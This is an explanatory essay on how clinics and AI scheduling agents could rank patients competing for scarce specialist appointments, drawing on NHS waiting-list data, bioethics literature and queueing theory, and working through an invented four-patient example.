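# How an AI scheduling agent should allocate scarce appointments among competing patients

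## How clinics give out appointments and what a scheduling agent decides

Many specialist services have more patients than appointments, so patients wait, and somebody has to decide who is seen next. Receptionists, booking clerks and nurses have traditionally done this. Some clinics now give part of the work to a scheduling agent, which is software, usually built on a language model, that can read a booking system, contact patients, and book, move or cancel appointments.

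When appointments are scarce, offering the next one to one patient means withholding it from others, some of whom are in pain or getting worse. Scheduling is then a form of rationing, whoever does it, though hospitals tend to treat it as administrative work.

At the end of June 2026, 7.3 million cases in England were waiting to start non-emergency specialist treatment, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026). They belonged to about 6.2 million people, since one person can be waiting for more than one treatment. The median wait so far was 11.9 weeks, and 8% of cases had waited more than 38 weeks. The official standard is that 92% of cases should have waited no more than 18 weeks, but 65.8% had. For August, *NHS backlog data analysis*, from the British doctors' union, the BMA, gives 7.37 million cases and a median wait of 12.2 weeks.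 The United States has no national list comparable to England's monthly figures. A 2025 survey by the staffing company AMN Healthcare, cited in Kayser's *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (2026), put the average wait for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor at 23.5 days across US metropolitan areas. This isn't directly comparable with the English figures, which cover specialist treatment.

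### From referral to visit

A specialist appointment usually begins when a family doctor examines a patient, decides that they should see a specialist, and sends a referral. At the hospital, a clinician reads the referral and gives it an urgency category based on how soon the patient should be seen. The categories used here run from P1, the most urgent, to P4, routine. Each has a target wait, which is the longest wait the clinic considers acceptable for that category. The referral then joins the waiting list.

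A booker offers the patient a date, the patient accepts it or asks for another, and the booking system stores the result. Before the visit, the patient may cancel or the clinician may fall ill. The patient may also be a no-show, someone who misses the appointment without cancelling it. The time is then usually lost because nobody knew early enough to fill it. If the patient cancels with some notice, the clinic has a freed slot, an appointment that becomes available because someone cancelled or the clinic added a session. The booker then has to find a patient for the slot and decide whether the patient who cancelled keeps their old place in the queue.

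The recorded length of a wait depends on rules for when to start and stop counting. NHS England starts the clock at referral and stops it when treatment begins, when the patient or clinician opts for active monitoring, when the clinician decides against treatment, or when the patient declines treatment or dies. A first visit doesn't necessarily stop the clock, and many people on the list have already seen someone and are waiting for a scan or an operation. Until October 2015, if a patient waiting for admission had declined at least two reasonable offers, hospitals could leave out the time between the earliest date offered and the date the patient became available in some of the figures they reported. These patients' recorded waits therefore depended partly on which offers a clerk had logged as reasonable.

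People also leave the list without any record of a completed pathway. In June 2026 hospitals opened about 312,000 more pathways than they completed. If every month had looked like that, the list would have grown by millions in a year, yet it ended June 95,545 cases shorter than twelve months earlier. NHS England uses the label "unreported removals" for the figure that reconciles pathways opened and completed with the actual change in the list. A shorter list therefore does not necessarily mean that more patients got care, which matters when judging scheduling software.

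### Kinds of scheduling software

The oldest kind is fixed-rule waitlist software. The clinic enters conditions, such as the type of visit, the clinician and the days a patient can come, and the program sends offers to patients who meet them, either in a set order or all at once. Its behaviour can be odd or unfair, but a manager can read the rule to see why a patient received an offer. The rule may have little to do with medicine. For example, one product sold on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, ranks candidates for rescheduling by time of day, weekday and length of appointment.

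An optimisation program looks at many patients and many slots together. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if patient *i* gets slot *j* and 0 if not, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be the cost the clinic attaches to that pairing: a high number for making an urgent patient wait for a late slot, say. The program searches for the assignment with the smallest total

Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

under the conditions that every slot goes to exactly one patient and no patient gets more than one. With a single slot to fill, this comes down to picking the patient with the lowest cost, which is no different from taking the top of a ranked list. With several, the program can do things a ranked list cannot, such as giving Thursday to a less urgent patient because the urgent one needs an interpreter who works on Fridays. All the moral content sits in the costs, and somebody has to choose them.

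A language-model agent instead receives written instructions, a list of functions it may call, and the conversation so far. It produces either a message to the patient or a function call. Other software runs the call and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. An agent that does this over the phone is a generative AI voice agent, which *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) defines as a conversational system, powered by a large language model, that understands and produces natural speech in real time. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells such agents. In *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)*, AWS says that they plan and act, unlike fixed scripted workflows.

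That flexibility makes it harder to tell what determines the order of patients. A clinic can compute the order in ordinary code and use the model only for conversation, or it can write the policy into the instructions in plain English and rely on the model to apply it. If the clinic doesn't specify priority at all, the order depends on whatever the model picked up in training. Designs can also be mixed. *MedScrubCrew*, a research system from 2025, combines language-model agents with a stable-matching algorithm, which pairs members of two groups so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Its developers listed real-world pilots as future work.

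### What agents were doing in clinics in late 2026

On 17 November 2026, AWS announced that its product Amazon Connect Health could handle patients' incoming calls by itself, including several requests in one conversation. Appointment management, previously in preview, is now on general sale. According to the product's web page, *Amazon Connect Health*, the agent schedules, reschedules and cancels visits against live availability, checks insurance, and follows the health system's own triage rules for specialty visits. AWS's *Agent customization* describes an "AI autonomy" setting with which a clinic either lets the agent complete the booking or has it collect the patient's preferences for staff to complete the booking. Tasks that the clinic leaves unticked go to a human representative.

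The results AWS has given so far are mostly about phone calls. At UC San Diego Health, an AWS spokesperson told Kayser, the product cut about one minute from calls that averaged four, which frees roughly 630 staff hours a week from checking patients' identities, and 30% fewer callers hung up before getting help. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the agent since June, also for identity checks, on thousands of calls a week. These improvements are useful if the company's numbers are accurate, but they don't show whether sicker patients got appointments sooner. AWS also credits automated patient contact with cutting waiting lists by 9–14% at NHS Midlands and Lancashire. That result is more relevant, but contacting patients can shorten a list by finding those who no longer want an appointment as well as by filling slots.

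Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, described one that contacts patients first. In an interview covered in Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026), co-founder Clay Bavor said the agent contacted someone overdue for screening, asked when they were free, checked three nearby clinics, and followed up with an appointment and reminders. Bavor said the outreach had doubled mammogram scheduling, but did not name the provider or say how many people had the mammogram. Sierra charges its customers per successful result, and a booking can count as one. Health Data Management suggests that a provider also track how many eligible patients the agent reached and how many completed the exam. I would want those figures too before calling the agent a success at screening rather than just booking.

 

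Scale AI, a company best known for supplying training data, offered the scheduling agent with the broadest role. The agent, described in *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026), triages referrals by clinical urgency and matches each to a suitable slot, so it does the clinician's step as well as the booker's. It can also move patients who already have appointments to fit urgent patients in. The announcement included no measured scheduling results.

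### One cancelled Thursday appointment

Suppose on a Tuesday a patient cancels an appointment for that Thursday, and four people on the waiting list could use it. The patients, their waits and the targets are invented.

| Patient | Category | Days waited | Target wait | Position against target | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P2 | 20 | 42 days | 22 days left | Flexible, rarely misses visits |
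| B | P3 | 100 | 84 days | 16 days over | None |
| C | P2 | 35 | 42 days | 7 days left | Needs an interpreter, has no portal account, has missed two visits |
| D | P4 | 200 | 120 days | 80 days over | Has software that answers offers within seconds |

Patient D's software is realistic. Hughes (2026) reported in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* that the American booking site Zocdoc opened its service to patients' own AI agents in October 2026.

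The agent first has to be notified that a slot is open. AWS has published a design in which a new entry in the record system (an insurer's authorisation) starts an "orchestrator" agent that directs other agents for eligibility, booking and reminders. A cancellation could start the scheduling agent in the same way. If nothing starts it, the slot stays open and in effect goes to whoever requests it first, probably D through D's software.

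Next, the agent reads data from the clinic's record system. AWS's *Epic EHR integration*, the guide for connecting Amazon's agent to the widely used Epic system, lists calls that fetch open slots, future appointments, clinicians, locations, demographic details and insurance cover. None of the listed calls is described as reading a waiting list or a referral's urgency category. This information may be enough for answering the phone, with the triage rules supplied separately. It would not be enough for filling the Thursday slot, because the agent could not tell from it that A and C are P2.

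The agent then checks eligibility, removing patients who need a different clinician or a longer visit, or who cannot come at two days' notice. Even these routine checks could exclude C. If the clinic's interpreters need three days' notice, or if the clinic sends offers only through the patient portal, C will be removed before anyone compares C's need with the other patients', so even a fair ranking rule would not help.

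The agent now ranks the remaining patients, perhaps by a priority score, a number computed for each waiting patient. If it ranks by urgency and breaks ties by longest wait, C comes first. If it ranks by wait alone, D comes first. A clinic that mainly wants the slot used would pick A. B comes first under none of these rules, despite being past the target wait and more urgent than D. The choice of rule also determines who is overtaken. A clinic overtakes a patient when it books someone else ahead of them who is less urgent, or who is equally urgent but has waited less time. Only C can be given the slot without anyone being overtaken.

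Once the agent has ranked the patients, it has to offer them the slot. If it sends a batch offer, which goes to several patients at once and gives the slot to the first who accepts, D gets it within seconds and the ranking hardly matters. If it offers the slot to one patient at a time, in ranked order, the reply deadline and the language of the offer matter a great deal. In July 2026 AWS described its patient-facing features as supporting English only, so a call in English to C may fail even when C is first in line.

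Finally, the agent writes the change back to the scheduling system. Amazon's Epic connection gives it separate functions for booking and cancelling. If the patient who accepts already has a later appointment, Webex Connect's *EPIC Reschedule Appointment Flow Template* books the new one and checks the confirmation before cancelling the old one, so that a failed booking does not leave the patient without an appointment. The cancellation frees another slot, and the process starts again for another patient.

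The agent may also record the outcome of offers that nobody accepted. Suppose it messages C in English, gets no reply, and logs "no response". The next time a slot opens, C's record shows two missed visits and an unanswered offer, so C seems less likely to attend than before. A clerk reading the log later cannot tell whether a patient turned down an appointment or never received a usable offer, unless the log also includes the language and channel of the message.

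## Which claims on an appointment should count

Any order for patients A to D depends on a view about which facts give someone a claim to be seen sooner. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue that this is a question of values, although hospitals often describe it as a medical judgement. A doctor can establish how ill a patient is and how well a treatment is likely to work, but those facts don't determine whether the sicker patient or the one with better prospects should go first. The paper distinguishes insufficient principles, which leave out something that matters, from flawed ones, which count something that shouldn't matter. A clinic can fix an insufficient principle by adding others, but adding others to a flawed principle doesn't remove the flaw.

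They had organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds in mind, where the person who loses out may die. A patient who doesn't get Thursday's appointment will usually get another one, so most of the dispute in a clinic is about who should wait.

### Urgency and severity

Urgency is the harm that further delay will do. The argument for putting urgency first is that a slot prevents the most harm when it goes to the patient who would lose most by waiting. People easily confuse urgency with severity, which is how bad the condition is.

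Let *B*(*t*) be the healthy life a patient gains if treatment starts at time *t*, compared with never having it. Urgency is the rate at which that gain shrinks, −d*B*/d*t*. Severity is the gap between the patient's present health and full health. A patient in steady, treatable pain has some urgency, because each month of delay means one less month of relief. But a severely ill patient may have very little urgency if the disease advances slowly or another therapy controls it.

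A Dutch research group has estimated urgency in this sense for dozens of operations. Its paper *Minimizing population health loss due to scarcity in OR capacity* defines urgency as the health lost per unit of delay. The group's model compares a patient's expected health after a two-week wait with that after a 52-week wait, and converts the difference into a monthly loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Gravesteijn, Krijkamp and Busschbach, in *Minimizing Population Health Loss in Times of Scarce Surgical Capacity*, put the loss at 0.23 DALY a month for bypass surgery on diseased leg arteries, or about twelve weeks of healthy life for each month of waiting. For removing a thyroid cancer, which most people would probably have guessed was more urgent, they found a loss of 0.01 DALY a month, or under four days.

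Some of the inputs rest on expert judgement. Van Alphen, van Hof and colleagues (2022) extended the model to 28 common operations in *Minimising population health loss in times of scarce surgical capacity*. Panels of doctors supplied all the quality-of-life values, and the survival figures for 13 operations came from expert opinion. Even so, a second panel produced almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.983). Fitting a pacemaker ranked first, at 0.054 DALY a month, and removing half the thyroid for a benign growth ranked last, at 0.006.

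Urgency also depends on what the patient receives while waiting. *Modeling Health Effects of Alternative Treatment Options during Surgical Delay* (Van Alphen, Venema and colleagues, 2026) compared surgery with the best substitute for it. Patients who had medicines instead of a pacemaker lost 0.13 DALY a month. For advanced cancer of the larynx, chemotherapy with radiation did as well as surgery, within the margin of error. Fewer than half of patients survive five years with either treatment. These patients are severely ill and need treatment soon, but they have a weak claim on the next operating slot.

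For cancer more widely, the best-known estimates come from *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 34 studies covering 1.27 million patients and seven cancers. Each four-week delay to surgery was associated with a 6–8% higher risk of death. The researchers assumed that the risk multiplies with time, so a hazard ratio *h* for four weeks becomes *h*^(*w*/4) for *w* weeks. That gives an increase of roughly 1.5–1.9% per week, and 26% for a twelve-week delay to breast cancer surgery. These increases are relative, so if 12% of breast cancer patients would die without any delay, the figure the researchers use, a four-week delay adds about one death per hundred patients. They left out prostate cancer because it usually grows so slowly that delays of this length probably don't raise mortality.

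Later estimates vary more. For a twelve-week delay, *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* reports a 39% higher risk of death from any cause, and *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* gives the same figure for its combined cohorts. But *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* found a hazard ratio of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.05). In all three analyses, results varied sharply between the underlying studies. The lung result may reflect what Hanna and colleagues call the waiting time paradox, in which doctors treat the patients with the worst outlook fastest, so short waits can look as deadly as long ones. Software trained on raw hospital records could underestimate the benefit of prompt treatment for the same reason.

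These figures are useful for setting target waits for different conditions, but an agent can't use them to work out how much patient C would lose by waiting another week. They are averages, and they count from diagnosis, which many people waiting for a first visit don't have yet.

Persad and colleagues call treating the sickest first inherently flawed when scarcity persists. Giving a liver to the patient who is acutely ill today may leave a healthier-looking patient with progressive disease worse off later. This objection has less force if urgency means the harm that delay would cause, because a patient who is about to deteriorate then scores highly. Doctors can still game this measure. Some American transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were, and a family doctor can write "urgent" on a referral for much the same reason. Under a strict urgency rule, routine patients may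 also never be seen if more urgent ones keep arriving.

### Expected benefit and being worst off

Ranking by expected benefit means ranking by *B*(*t*) itself, which can give a very different order from ranking by urgency. In the Dutch figures, a knee replacement raises quality of life from 0.73 to 0.86, where 1 is full health. Over an assumed 15 years, that adds about two healthy years, but a month's delay loses only 0.13/12, or 0.011, of a year. If the clinic will eventually treat everyone, the knee patient gets nearly all of the benefit even after waiting, so urgency is the better guide to who goes first. Total benefit matters more when some people will never be treated.

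Maximising benefit is appealing because it produces as much health as possible from scarce care. But it ignores who receives that health, and the usual measures can count against disabled people. Persad and colleagues cite a British scale that rates a year with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of a healthy year, so ten more years of such a life count as only 8.5 healthy years. Someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair might reasonably value those ten years as highly as anyone else would.

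Prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains for the worst off, would correct for some of this. If two patients would lose equally by waiting, the one in worse condition has the stronger claim, so severity again counts in its own right. The objection is that this rule can give appointments to people whom a visit will hardly help.

People also disagree about who is worst off. Persad and colleagues judge this by people's whole lives rather than their present illness, and their "complete lives" system gives people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of scarce life-saving treatment. They call it premature to accept that system for health care as a whole, so it does not justify ordering a dermatology list by age. Others count social disadvantage, and some health systems have adjusted priority by ethnicity or deprivation.

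### Time waited and equal chances

John and Millum (2020) argue in *First Come, First Served?* that waiting does not in itself give anyone a claim, though patients who have waited longest tend to feel that they are next. If a government announces that it will distribute a scarce flu drug and publish its criteria by the end of the week, people who start queuing on Monday don't oblige it to serve them in order. Similarly, shoppers resent someone with two items who pushes in ahead of them, but not someone who uses the express checkout, even though both leave before people who arrived earlier.

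The two philosophers use the idea of fair play to explain the difference. A queue works because everyone in it holds back, and a person who jumps it takes advantage of the others' restraint. A clinic that has told patients it will see them in order has also made a commitment. These duties apply only where the queue is already reasonably just, and they don't show that a clinic should set up a queue.

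The case for a queue among patients with similar claims is that it is easy to run, hard to buy a way through, and keeps waits relatively equal. John and Millum illustrate the last point with six patients who join a list over three days, two each day, while one organ arrives daily. In order of arrival, they wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If a patient from the third day swaps places with one from the second, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. The total is nine days in both cases, but the squared deviations from the average add up to 9.5 instead of 5.5. The argument depends on a day's wait harming everyone equally. That may be roughly true of two P2 patients but is plainly untrue of a P2 and a P4, which is a good reason to use waiting time within an urgency category before using it across categories.

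Persad and colleagues would exclude first come, first served because, in practice, it favours people who hear about things early, travel quickly, and can queue without losing pay or having to find childcare. John and Millum reply that a clinic can help the patients who struggle, and that lotteries have the same weakness, since wealthy Americans improve their odds of a transplant by joining waiting lists in several places. On a referral list, the unfairness often arises before the queue starts. In England, waiting time is counted from referral, so if a person takes two months to get an appointment with a family doctor, those months don't count. John and Millum argue that no starting point has special moral standing, and that a clinic may choose the one that works most fairly. It could count from the first request for help, if it has a record of that.

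A lottery gives patients equal chances without a queue. It is quick, needs little information and resists corruption. Persad and colleagues include it in a larger system but would not use it alone, because a coin toss would ignore the difference between someone who could gain 40 years of life and someone who could gain four months. A lottery fits best between patients whose claims are nearly equal, and some philosophers think that fairness requires one there. John and Millum think that order of arrival can be just as fair, provided that the allocator can't predict who will come first and that no fixed trait decides it. Alphabetical order fails the second condition because the same names always come first. Scheduling software has to break ties somehow, and a programmer who lets it sort by surname may not realize that this is a rule for choosing between patients.

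### The patient's own preference

A patient may prefer a clinician they already know, or want more time before deciding about an operation. The next available appointment is then of little use to them, however high they are on the list. The argument for counting preference is partly that the patient's choice deserves respect and partly that nobody gains from an unwanted appointment.

Giving priority to whoever wants the slot most is harder to justify. The legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, whose work John and Millum discuss, suggest that effort can show how much a person expects to gain. The usual example is football fans who camp outside a box office. But effort is a poor measure when it is harder for some people than for others. A shift worker may want the visit badly and still be unable to ring at nine in the morning. A patient's preferences should therefore determine which appointments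 they are offered, but not their place on the list.

### Claims that most accounts exclude

In the 1960s, committees in Seattle chose who would get scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers, which critics thought indefensible. Persad and colleagues would count usefulness only in narrow cases, such as essential health staff in a public health emergency, and they do not treat ability to pay as a plausible basis for allocating life-saving care. Connections and persistence are also poor grounds for priority. John and Millum describe a dermatologist who fits a golfing partner in the next day, and a scheduling agent could end up favouring patients who message it repeatedly.

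Whether past missed appointments should count is more disputed. A clinic might hold C's two missed visits against C because C deserves a penalty, because a penalty will deter others, or because C seems likely to miss this one too.

Desert conflicts with what Bioethics Today's *Pandemic Justice* calls medicine's "non-judgmental regard", under which doctors treat the drunk driver as well as the other people hurt in the crash. The clinic would also have to find out why C didn't come, and the reason may be that the letter was in a language C can't read. Some philosophers would let personal responsibility break a tie between otherwise equal patients, and a language model may have its own bias on this question. Deterrence can work only on patients who know about the penalty and were able to attend.

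The worry about waste is more serious, because an empty slot helps nobody. Suppose, for illustration, that A has a 95% chance of attending and C has a 70% chance. C should still get the slot if waiting would harm C more than about 1.36 times (0.95/0.70) as much as it would harm A. A phone call from an interpreter may also raise C's chance of attending, so the clinic can use C's record to decide whether to make that call, without changing C's place on the list.

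### What the public wants from waiting lists

Much of the recent evidence on public attitudes comes from the Netherlands. In *Societal Preferences For Prioritizing Patients*, Reckers-Droog, van Alphen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,046 people to make 14 choices each about which patients with breast cancer, deafness or a worn knee should have surgery first. Respondents favoured patients who had breast cancer, were in worse health before surgery, gained more from it or had waited longer. They were less inclined to put older patients first, except when the patients were deaf. Respondents differed more in the strength of these preferences than in their direction.

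*Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients* (Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog, 2026) asked 25 people to think aloud as they made similar choices. Several considered waiting time a fair criterion, yet participants often set first come, first served aside in favour of age, life expectancy or health gain. They generally found a three-month wait acceptable. Some took an 18-month wait as a sign that the case wasn't urgent and could wait a little longer, but that reasoning would leave D waiting indefinitely. Participants also considered work, family and contribution to society, which most ethicists want to exclude. The sample was small and included nobody with a low level of education, so the study is better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view.

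Participants' preference for treating breast cancer may have been a response to the word "cancer" more than to the harm of delay in the case before them. The instructions said that surgery would not change how long patients lived, but some participants ignored this because they didn't believe it. A clinic that simply adopted the public's ranking of conditions could end up giving priority to the conditions people dread. Doctors and the public also seem to largely agree on how bad the conditions are. In *Surgical prioritization based on decision model outcomes*, the model's ranking of ten operations hardly depends on whether physicians or citizens value the health states. Conflict is therefore more likely to come from the choice of principles, and a survey can't show which principle is right.

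### Fair procedure when disagreement lasts

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing about such principles. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, sets conditions on how an institution decides. It must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that people looking for fair terms would accept as relevant. Patients must be able to appeal, and the institution must revise its rules when better evidence or arguments appear. Someone must also have the power to enforce these conditions.

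Persad and colleagues also want allocation systems that the public can understand, discuss and revise, but they add that a fair procedure cannot guarantee a just result. A clinic could publish a rule favouring people in paid work, explain it clearly, hear every appeal, and still treat retired patients unjustly. In *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, Filleul and Racine (2025) criticise rules that experts deduce from principles, in particular Haustein and Jox's proposal that a mental health centre should serve the latest arrivals first. Reindersma and colleagues recount that another expert rule, a guideline from Dutch doctors' organisations for intensive-care triage on non-medical grounds, caused a public outcry when the media reported it during the pandemic.

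To meet these conditions, a clinic with a scheduling agent would publish the ordering rule in words that patients can follow. For each offer, it would record the facts that decided the order, so that B can learn why C came first, and it would name a person who can correct mistakes. An appeal will nearly always come after Thursday's slot has been taken, so the remedy has to be a corrected urgency category or a better place in line for the next slot. Appeals also favour confident people who write good letters, so staff should review the cases of some patients who were passed over and never complained.

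### What each claim means for the Thursday slot

| Claim | Who comes first | What the clinic still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A or C | Which of the two would lose more by waiting |
| Expected benefit | Unclear | How much the visit would help each patient |
| Time waited | D | How much harm the 200 days have done |
| Equal chances | Anyone, at one in four | Whether the four are close enough for a lottery |
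| Being worst off | Unclear | Who is in most pain or least able to cope |
| Preference | Whoever wants Thursday | What the patients would say if asked |

Between the two P2 patients, C has the better claim because C has waited longer, unless a clinician knows something that the category doesn't show. A's flexibility is also a mild reason to offer C the slot, since A can more easily take a later one. The clinic should give some weight to D's long wait but none to the speed of D's software. B is still neither the most urgent patient nor the one who has waited longest, so B's chances depend largely on how the clinic combines urgency and waiting time.

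## Ranking rules that combine urgency with time waited

A rule that counts both urgency and waiting can put patient B first, which none of the simple rules does. In the table below, *w* is the number of days a patient has waited, *T* is the target wait for the patient's category, and *b* is the number of points a patient in that category gains per day. The table uses invented rates of 4 points a day for P2, 1.5 for P3 and 0.5 for P4.

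| Rule | Priority score | A | B | C | D | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Category, then *w* | P2, 20 | P3, 100 | P2, 35 | P4, 200 | C |
| First come, first served | *w* | 20 | 100 | 35 | 200 | D |
| Target ratio | *w*/*T* | 0.48 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.67 | D |
| Accumulating priority | *b* × *w* | 80 | 150 | 140 | 100 | B |

Ranking patients by their chance of attending would pick A and would always pass over C, whatever the reason for C's missed visits. Under strict priority, waiting time counts only within a category, so D can wait indefinitely.

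First come, first served protects D but ignores urgency. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026) simulated a six-hour session at an Indian district hospital with 368 synthetic patients and six doctors. When doctors saw patients in order of arrival, critical patients waited 36 minutes on average, about the same as patients with minor complaints. Sorting patients into four fixed categories at registration cut the average wait for critical patients to 0.9 minutes and raised it for patients with minor complaints to 86 minutes. The average across all patients also rose, from 33 to 42 minutes, probably because critical patients had the longest consultations in the simulation, which delayed everyone behind them.

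The target ratio favours urgent patients more, since their targets are shorter. *Prediction accuracy versus rescheduling flexibility in elective surgery management* (2025) measures the urgency of an operation in much the same way, as 360 divided by the longest acceptable wait in days. The weakness of the ratio is that it ranks a patient who is 67% over a routine target above one who is just inside an urgent target. If none of the four patients got an appointment, C would take another 54 days to overtake D, and would by then have waited 89 days against a target of 42.

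Accumulating priority narrowly ranks B first. C gains points faster and would draw level with B in four days. If the clinic had set the P2 rate at 4.3 instead of 4, C would already be ahead. The clinic can't determine the right rate from patients' records, so it has to choose the rates and be able to defend them.

### Priority that grows with waiting

*A delay dependent queue discipline* (Kleinrock, 1964) proposed that customers start with zero priority and gain it steadily, at a rate that depends on their group. Earlier rules gave the designer of a queue too little control over how long one group waited compared with another. With a separate rate for each group, the designer can widen or narrow the differences in waiting time.

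Kleinrock and Finkelstein (1967), in *Time Dependent Priority Queues*, extended the idea. In their version, a customer from group *p* who arrived at time *T*₀ has this priority at time *t*:

*q*ₚ(*t*) = *b*ₚ (*t* − *T*₀)^*r*

Whoever has the highest priority when the server becomes free goes next. With *r* = 1, this is the rule in the table. The rule approaches strict priority, where waiting doesn't matter, as *r* approaches zero, and first come, first served as *r* grows without limit. Kleinrock and Finkelstein proved that a designer can replace any value of *r* with *r* = 1 and adjusted rates without changing the order in which customers are served, so a clinic only has to decide on the rates.

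Changing the rates doesn't add appointments. Kleinrock showed that a wide class of ranking rules all give the same average wait across groups, if each group is weighted by the work it brings. If all visits take equally long, this is the average wait of all patients. A rule in this class can therefore shorten B's wait only by lengthening someone else's.

Kleinrock and Finkelstein compared the rules for two groups by assigning a penalty to waiting. If the penalty rises in proportion to a group's average wait, strict priority gives the lowest total penalty. If it rises faster than that, accumulating priority does better than both strict priority and first come, first served once the system is busy enough. For example, suppose visits are equally long, penalties rise with the square of the average wait, and the penalty for a routine patient is half that for an urgent one. Accumulating priority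 then does better than both whenever the clinic is more than half full. At 95% of capacity, routine patients should gain points at about 47% of the urgent rate. The calculation uses only group averages, so it does not account for how unevenly waits fall within a group. Kleinrock and Finkelstein also did not prove that no other kind of rule would do better.

In a delayed version of the rule, less urgent patients start gaining points only after they have waited a set time, which favors urgent patients. If P3 patients gained nothing for their first 30 days, B would have 105 points and C would come first. But for some performance measures, having no delay is always better, so a clinic should check that a delay helps before adding one.

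All these scores also depend on the patient's category still being correct. Hospitals often have no automatic way to move patients up when their condition worsens, and may rely on them to get in touch. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) models patients who become more urgent while they wait, after eight hours on average. In one of its examples, a less urgent patient in twentieth place has a shorter expected wait than a more urgent patient in twentieth place, because moving to a more urgent category can shorten the wait. If a clinic never reviews categories, patients who get worse can't move up in this way.

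### When the clinic is overloaded

Accumulating priority works well when a clinic has some spare capacity. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, studied what happens when it has almost none. Let *ρ* be the load, meaning the work arriving divided by the work the clinic can do, and let *λ*ᵢ be the part of that load from category *i*. As *ρ* approaches 1, the average wait in category *i* approaches

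*W*ᵢ ≈ [1/(1 − *ρ*)] × (1/*b*ᵢ) / Σₖ(*λ*ₖ/*b*ₖ)

The sum is the same for every category, so average waits become proportional to 1/*b*, which means patients from every category have the same average score when their turn comes. With the invented rates, the waits for P2, P3 and P4 are in the ratio 1 : 2.67 : 8.

The ratio stays fixed as waits grow, which is bad for urgent patients. Suppose the three categories are equally common and the average wait is 70 days. P2 patients then wait 18 days, P3 patients 48 and P4 patients 144. If the average triples to 210 days, P2 patients wait 54 days, which is past their 42-day target, even though the clinic is still following its rule.

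Strict priority protects them much better. One example in Oz and colleagues has three almost equally common categories, a load of 99.9%, and accumulation rates of 3, 2 and 1. Their formulas give the following average times, measured in appointment lengths and including the appointment itself.

| Category | Strict priority | Accumulating priority |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent | 2.5 | About 550 |
| Middle | 5.5 | About 820 |
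| Least urgent | About 3,000 | About 1,640 |

If more work arrives than the clinic can do, the queue keeps growing. Under strict priority, only the least urgent category's queue grows, provided the clinic has enough capacity for the others, while under accumulating priority every category's queue grows.

This matters more when the overload is larger or lasts longer. If referrals exceed capacity by 5% and the three categories are equally common, each year of overload adds four or five days to the P2 wait, 12 to the P3 wait and 36 to the P4 wait under the invented rates. Strict priority would add 52 days for P4 and none for the others. A manager might reasonably accept a few extra days for P2 patients for a year to spare P4 patients 16 extra days. But overloads can last longer than a year. England's waiting list grew from 4.4 million in March 2020 to 7.6 million in June 2023, according to *High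 Volume Low Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (2026).

In a very busy system, Kleinrock and Finkelstein's calculation can favour accumulating priority, while Oz and colleagues recommend more protection for urgent patients. The results are mathematically compatible because they reflect different aims. Kleinrock and Finkelstein add up the burden of waiting across all patients, so a large enough reduction for routine patients can justify a longer wait for urgent ones. Oz and colleagues want the most urgent patients seen promptly, whatever happens to the rest. A clinic has to choose between these aims, and the second is easier to defend for conditions where a few weeks' delay can kill.

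Oz and colleagues suggest a mixed rule for heavy loads. The least urgent category waits until nobody else can use the slot, and the other categories accumulate points as before. On Thursday, B would still come first, with D last. A clinic could also switch rules as the load changes. In their simulation, the load jumps from 70% to 99.9% and all three queues grow, but after a switch to strict priority only the least urgent queue stays long. Knowing when to switch is hard because, over a short period, a clinic just under capacity looks much like one just over it.

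A long queue may also stop growing because patients leave it. Oz and colleagues describe reasonably priced private care as a safety valve for some of the excess demand. Private care would shorten the wait for patients who stay in the queue, but only some patients can afford it.

Upgrading patients can overload the urgent categories even when the number of patients stays the same. Gupta and colleagues also simulated an AI system that reassessed patients every five minutes and checked their medical histories. It moved about 111 of the 368 patients up, so the "high" category grew from 36 patients to about 178, nearly half of all patients. Patients in that category then waited 52 minutes on average, compared with 32 when doctors saw everyone in order of arrival. The simulation decided who got worse, and the 30 runs used a statistical stand-in for the language model, so the results don't show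 whether a real model would upgrade the right people.

### Holding slots for patients not yet referred

Ranking rules cover only patients already on the list, but a more urgent patient may be referred tomorrow. Suppose that seeing C on Thursday prevents one unit of harm, while seeing a new P1 patient would prevent five. If a held slot would go unused when no P1 patient is referred, the clinic should hold it only when the chance of such a referral is above one in five. C needs an interpreter and probably couldn't come at an hour's notice, so the clinic can't easily hold the slot and offer it to C at the last minute.

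Each appointment a clerk books changes which slots are left for later patients. Mathematicians model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the cost of each action, and the probability of each next state. Patrick, Puterman and Queyranne (2008), in *Dynamic Multipriority Patient Scheduling for a Diagnostic Resource*, built one after studying waits for CT scans in Vancouver, where half of the most urgent outpatients and three-quarters of the least urgent had waited longer than their targets.

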